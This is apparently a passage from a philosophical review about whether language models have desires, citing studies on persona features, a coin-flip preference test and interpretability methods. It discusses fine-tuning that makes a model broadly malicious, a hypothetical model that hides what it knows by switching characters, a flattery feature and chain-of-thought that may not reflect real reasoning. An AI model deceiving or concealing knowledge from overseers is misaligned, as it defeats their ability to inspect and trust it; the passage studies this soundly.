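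Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a model assigns a 5% chance to the Assistant being malicious. A malicious assistant would slip a security flaw into 60% of its programs, while an honest one would do so by accident in 2%. After one example with a flaw, the chance that the Assistant is malicious rises to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.019) = 61%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, both kinds of assistant would supply it equally often, and the chance would stay at 5%. This matches researchers' finding that the model does not become broadly malicious when they add such a request to the same training examples.

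Some evidence comes from inside the models. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of the assistant GPT-4o that had become malicious and found an internal feature that strongly controlled the behaviour. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Anthropic reports that in three models, characters differed most in how much they resembled an assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. According to Marks and colleagues, the same dimension exists in the base versions of these models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters.

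Post-training may do more than select a character, though. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which fewer than 1% of a post-trained model's features were specific to it, but these often concerned typical assistant behaviour such as refusing requests. They also cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), who trained small base models to solve difficult chess puzzles and found that the models appeared to gain new abilities.

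Critics can object that a character's goals are not real goals. Hamlet wants revenge, but that desire exists only in the fiction. If the Assistant is a character in the same sense, its goals are fictional too, and this position is no different from the first. Marks and colleagues could reply that people can predict what an assistant will do in new situations by considering what its character wants. That is true, and it distinguishes the Assistant from Hamlet, whose actions are fixed by the play. But the reply relies on the principle that a system has whatever desires best explain its behaviour, which is the third position.

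Marks and colleagues recognise that the character view may also leave something out. They imagine a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write as a version of Alice who lies, or it might write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system reliably withholds what it knows although neither character is hiding anything, so examining the characters would not reveal the motive.

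### A coin-flip test

Marks and colleagues compared an assistant with its own base model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written in a user's voice, that describes two tasks and a coin flip to decide between them. The assistant is to calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result of the flip. Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

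Earlier tests had placed the dice problem among the tasks that the assistant most preferred and the poisoning program among those it least preferred. The researchers paired each of five most-preferred tasks with each of five least-preferred ones and had heads lead to either task, which gave 50 versions. Across these, the assistant gave much higher probabilities to the coin result that led to the preferred task. The base model typically gave about 50% to each result.

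If the coin is fair, the base model's answer is the better prediction. Counting only heads and tails, the assistant's answer in the example gives heads a probability of about 99%. Its expected log loss is 0.5 × 0.011 + 0.5 × 4.49 ≈ 2.25 nats, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. So post-training made the model worse at predicting coins, and its errors lean toward what the Assistant prefers, which a pure predictor would have no reason to favor.

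This is some evidence that the Assistant has preferences that affect more than its own replies, but there are other explanations. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, that it may have learned to predict that stories will go the Assistant's way without preferring that they do, or that the Assistant's traits may show up in everything the network writes.

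The result for the base model is also limited. The researchers chose tasks that the assistant liked and disliked, so the test could show only whether the base model shared those preferences. The base model might favor other kinds of outcomes, such as ones that make a better story. To test for that, researchers would have to look for preferences in the base model first, then check whether they held up when the wording and setting changed.

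Outside conversations, assistants often behave like base models. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation markers, it treated the request as part of a computer file and filled in the rest of it. An agent that always wanted to help people would presumably have written the poem.

### Desires as the best explanation

Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether language models have beliefs and desires under existing philosophical theories. One of these is interpretationism, a view close to Dennett's, on which a system has desires if its behaviour is complex enough and desires are the best explanation of it, whatever is going on inside. They mostly discuss assistants.

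Goldstein and Levinstein first consider whether a system that only produces text can do enough to have beliefs and desires. They don't think this limit rules them out, because a person who could act only by typing could still have both. They then cite a study by Mei and colleagues (2024) in which assistants played the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. After playing the responder, ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers as the proposer. ChatGPT-4's offers did not change, but after playing the proposer, it tended to ask for less as the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein think these results suggest an ability to plan around other players. We would also expect the same results from a good imitation of people who had just played the other role.

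Coding agents, which are assistants with access to files and other tools, are better evidence. They can break a large task into parts, test their work and change plans when something fails. Like the robot that detours around a vase, they do many different things that serve a single goal. However, Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set the goals and that each session starts with no memory of the last. They also cite an argument that current training creates shallow habits that depend on the wording of the prompt. The objection that users set the goals is weak if, as the Sokoban network suggested, a goal can operate in a system even though somebody else chose it.

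They consider instability potentially the most serious threat. A small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, but a system that wanted something would pursue it however the user phrased the request. They offer two replies. Perhaps each session creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps the sessions share a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and the model sometimes says things it does not believe.

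Neither reply works well for a base model. If each text creates an agent, the story about Linda and David creates at least two who want the same job, and no single set of desires explains what both characters do. We could attribute desires to an author who wants to tell a good story, but then the agent changes again with the next text. A stable goal is also hard to identify, since a base model has no user to please. The obvious candidate is a desire to predict the text correctly, but like the loan tree's supposed desire to be right, it helps us predict the model's output only if we already know which answer is likely.

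Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence on whether language models have beliefs and desires is suggestive but not decisive. The evidence seems weaker for base models.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that outputs "I want to help" has not told us anything about what it wants. Interpretationists would reject the claim that models lack these intentions, because they hold that a system has intentions if attributing them best explains its behaviour. They can also judge a model's motivations by what it does with its tools instead of by what it says about itself.

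### Purposes of its own

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a condition that does not involve consciousness or life. What an agent does always depends on its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its repertoire of possible actions, and its environment, and its actions change all three in turn. An agent also starts with some goals and develops new ones while pursuing them. A capuchin monkey that wants food learns from others to crack things open with a stone, and may then start trying to crack open anything it finds.

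They say that a base model's core goal is always to predict the next word. They also say that even assistants with tools are not yet agents, because people still prescribe what these assistants do and learn. They think a case can be made, however, that the simulated characters whose Valentine's Day party was described earlier are agents within their simulated town.

The monkey's new goal serves its old one, at least to begin with. The same is true of a coding agent that sets out to fix a program and then decides to write a test for it. If that meets the condition for agency, some assistants were close to being agents in 2024 and are closer now. If it fails because the new goal disappears when the task ends, the condition is about memory. Memory may matter for being an individual with a history, but a person who forgot everything overnight could still want breakfast in the morning, so wanting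 something doesn't require lasting memory.

Their argument also leaves the question about motivation open. They say that every autonomous system is driven by a goal its designer set, and that only agents add purposes of their own. A system could therefore have a motivation without being an agent. For a base model, the designer's goal is prediction, so whether the model has even that motivation depends again on whether the training objective operates in the finished model.

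### A record of a system's beliefs and desires

Looking inside the models for motivations could settle some of these disputes. Chalmers proposes a research programme, propositional interpretability, that aims to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside, and attitudes to it include believing it, wanting it to be true and giving it a probability. Chalmers points out that a system that believes a certain group is often refused loans is very different from one that has this as a goal. An analyst who knew only that a system represented the group and the refusals could not tell which kind of system it was.

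The programme's main challenge is what Chalmers calls thought logging, building a second system to record the first one's most important attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the new goal of making that move, and the move itself. An extended log would also show which attitudes led to which.

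Chalmers allows a log to include generalised attitudes that do not require a mind, such as a thermostat's goal, to avoid arguments about whether machines have minds. A log for the loan tree could include its 75% forecast for Maria, but it is hard to see what goal the log would list.

No present method can produce such a log for a language model, but several produce parts of one:

| Method | How it works | What it could add to a log |
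|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Disrupt part of the input, then restore internal activity piece by piece until the right answer returns | One fact at a time, which the researcher chooses |
| Probing | Train a classifier to work out a fact from internal activity | Facts for which the researcher has correct examples |
| Sparse autoencoders | Rewrite internal activity as a small number of active features out of millions | Many concepts, including unexpected ones, but few whole propositions |
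| Chain of thought | Have the model write out its reasoning | Whole propositions and goals, which may not be the ones that produced the answer |

Researchers used causal tracing on GPT-J, a base model, to find where it stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They could then edit the model so that it placed the tower in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there. But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", though a person who believed the tower was in Rome probably would.

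The best-known work with sparse autoencoders studied the assistant Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, about 100 of which were active at any one time. Slightly fewer than half seemed to have a clear meaning, according to Claude's own analysis. When researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the assistant talked about the bridge constantly.

### Why desires are harder to find than beliefs

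A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active when the assistant flattered people. Chalmers warns that the assistant might just have a flattering manner, as some people do without intending it, rather than an explicit goal of flattering people. Strengthening the feature would produce more flattery in either case.

A more basic problem with probes is that someone has to label the training examples. Researchers can train a probe to detect a black piece on a certain square because they can follow the game to know whether the piece is there. To train a probe for wanting Maria's loan approved, they would need examples labeled by whether the model wanted this, which is what they are trying to find out. Chalmers notes that it is not obvious how to extend probing to goals without independent information about them.

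The problem arises because beliefs and desires have different directions of fit. Researchers can test whether an internal state is a belief about the board by changing the board and checking whether the state changes to match. A desire need not change to match anything, so to identify one they mostly have to find out what the state makes the system do.

With a text predictor, researchers must also find out whose desire they have detected. They could label the lenders' letters by whether the writer earned a commission, and a probe might then detect a state that represents the writer's wish to get loans approved. The state would make "approved" more likely, as it would if the wish were the model's own. But it would represent the writer, as Othello-GPT's internal state represents the board. To show that the model itself had the wish, researchers would need to find that wish affecting its predictions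 in letters by many different writers, including cautious ones.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding its desires. They point out that people sometimes act on a claim without believing it, as a lawyer might when she accepts for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent. To tell acceptance from belief, we have to see whether a person's attitude changes when the stakes change but the evidence stays the same, and a probe trained in one setting cannot show this. They think finding desires will likewise require studying how models behave in many different settings.

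Chalmers could agree with much of this, since his project allows an analyst to use facts about a system's environment and what it would do under other conditions, as well as its current internal state. The coin-flip test shows why behavioural and internal evidence are both useful. The model's behaviour suggests a preference, but researchers would have to look inside the model to tell a leaked character trait from a general expectation that things will go well.

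### Is this more than a global explanation?

A complete global explanation of a base model would give its probabilities after every possible text. Dazeley and colleagues would presumably say that this leaves nothing to explain about its motivation, because its only need is to predict. Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation of a system will often predict its behaviour better than one based on beliefs and goals. But he thinks explanations based on beliefs and goals are easier for people to understand, capture patterns that algorithmic ones miss, and can show why the system did something.

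The letter about Maria supports him, though not quite in the way he intends. Suppose the model writes that the lender has approved her loan. The need to predict does not explain this, because it is the same whatever the model writes. The cheerful greeting could be called the cause, but a mention of a sales target or a boast about last month's loans would have had the same effect, because all of these suggest that the writer wants the loan to go through. If the model uses a single internal estimate of what the writer wants, as Othello-GPT uses an estimate of the board, then that estimate is the best short explanation of this letter and of many others.

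This explanation is local and refers to a desire. Because it differs from one letter to the next, it is neither a global explanation nor a statement of the training objective. It also does not require the model to want anything, since the desire is the imagined officer's. Researchers could test the explanation by changing the internal estimate, leaving the greeting alone, and checking whether the approval becomes a refusal.
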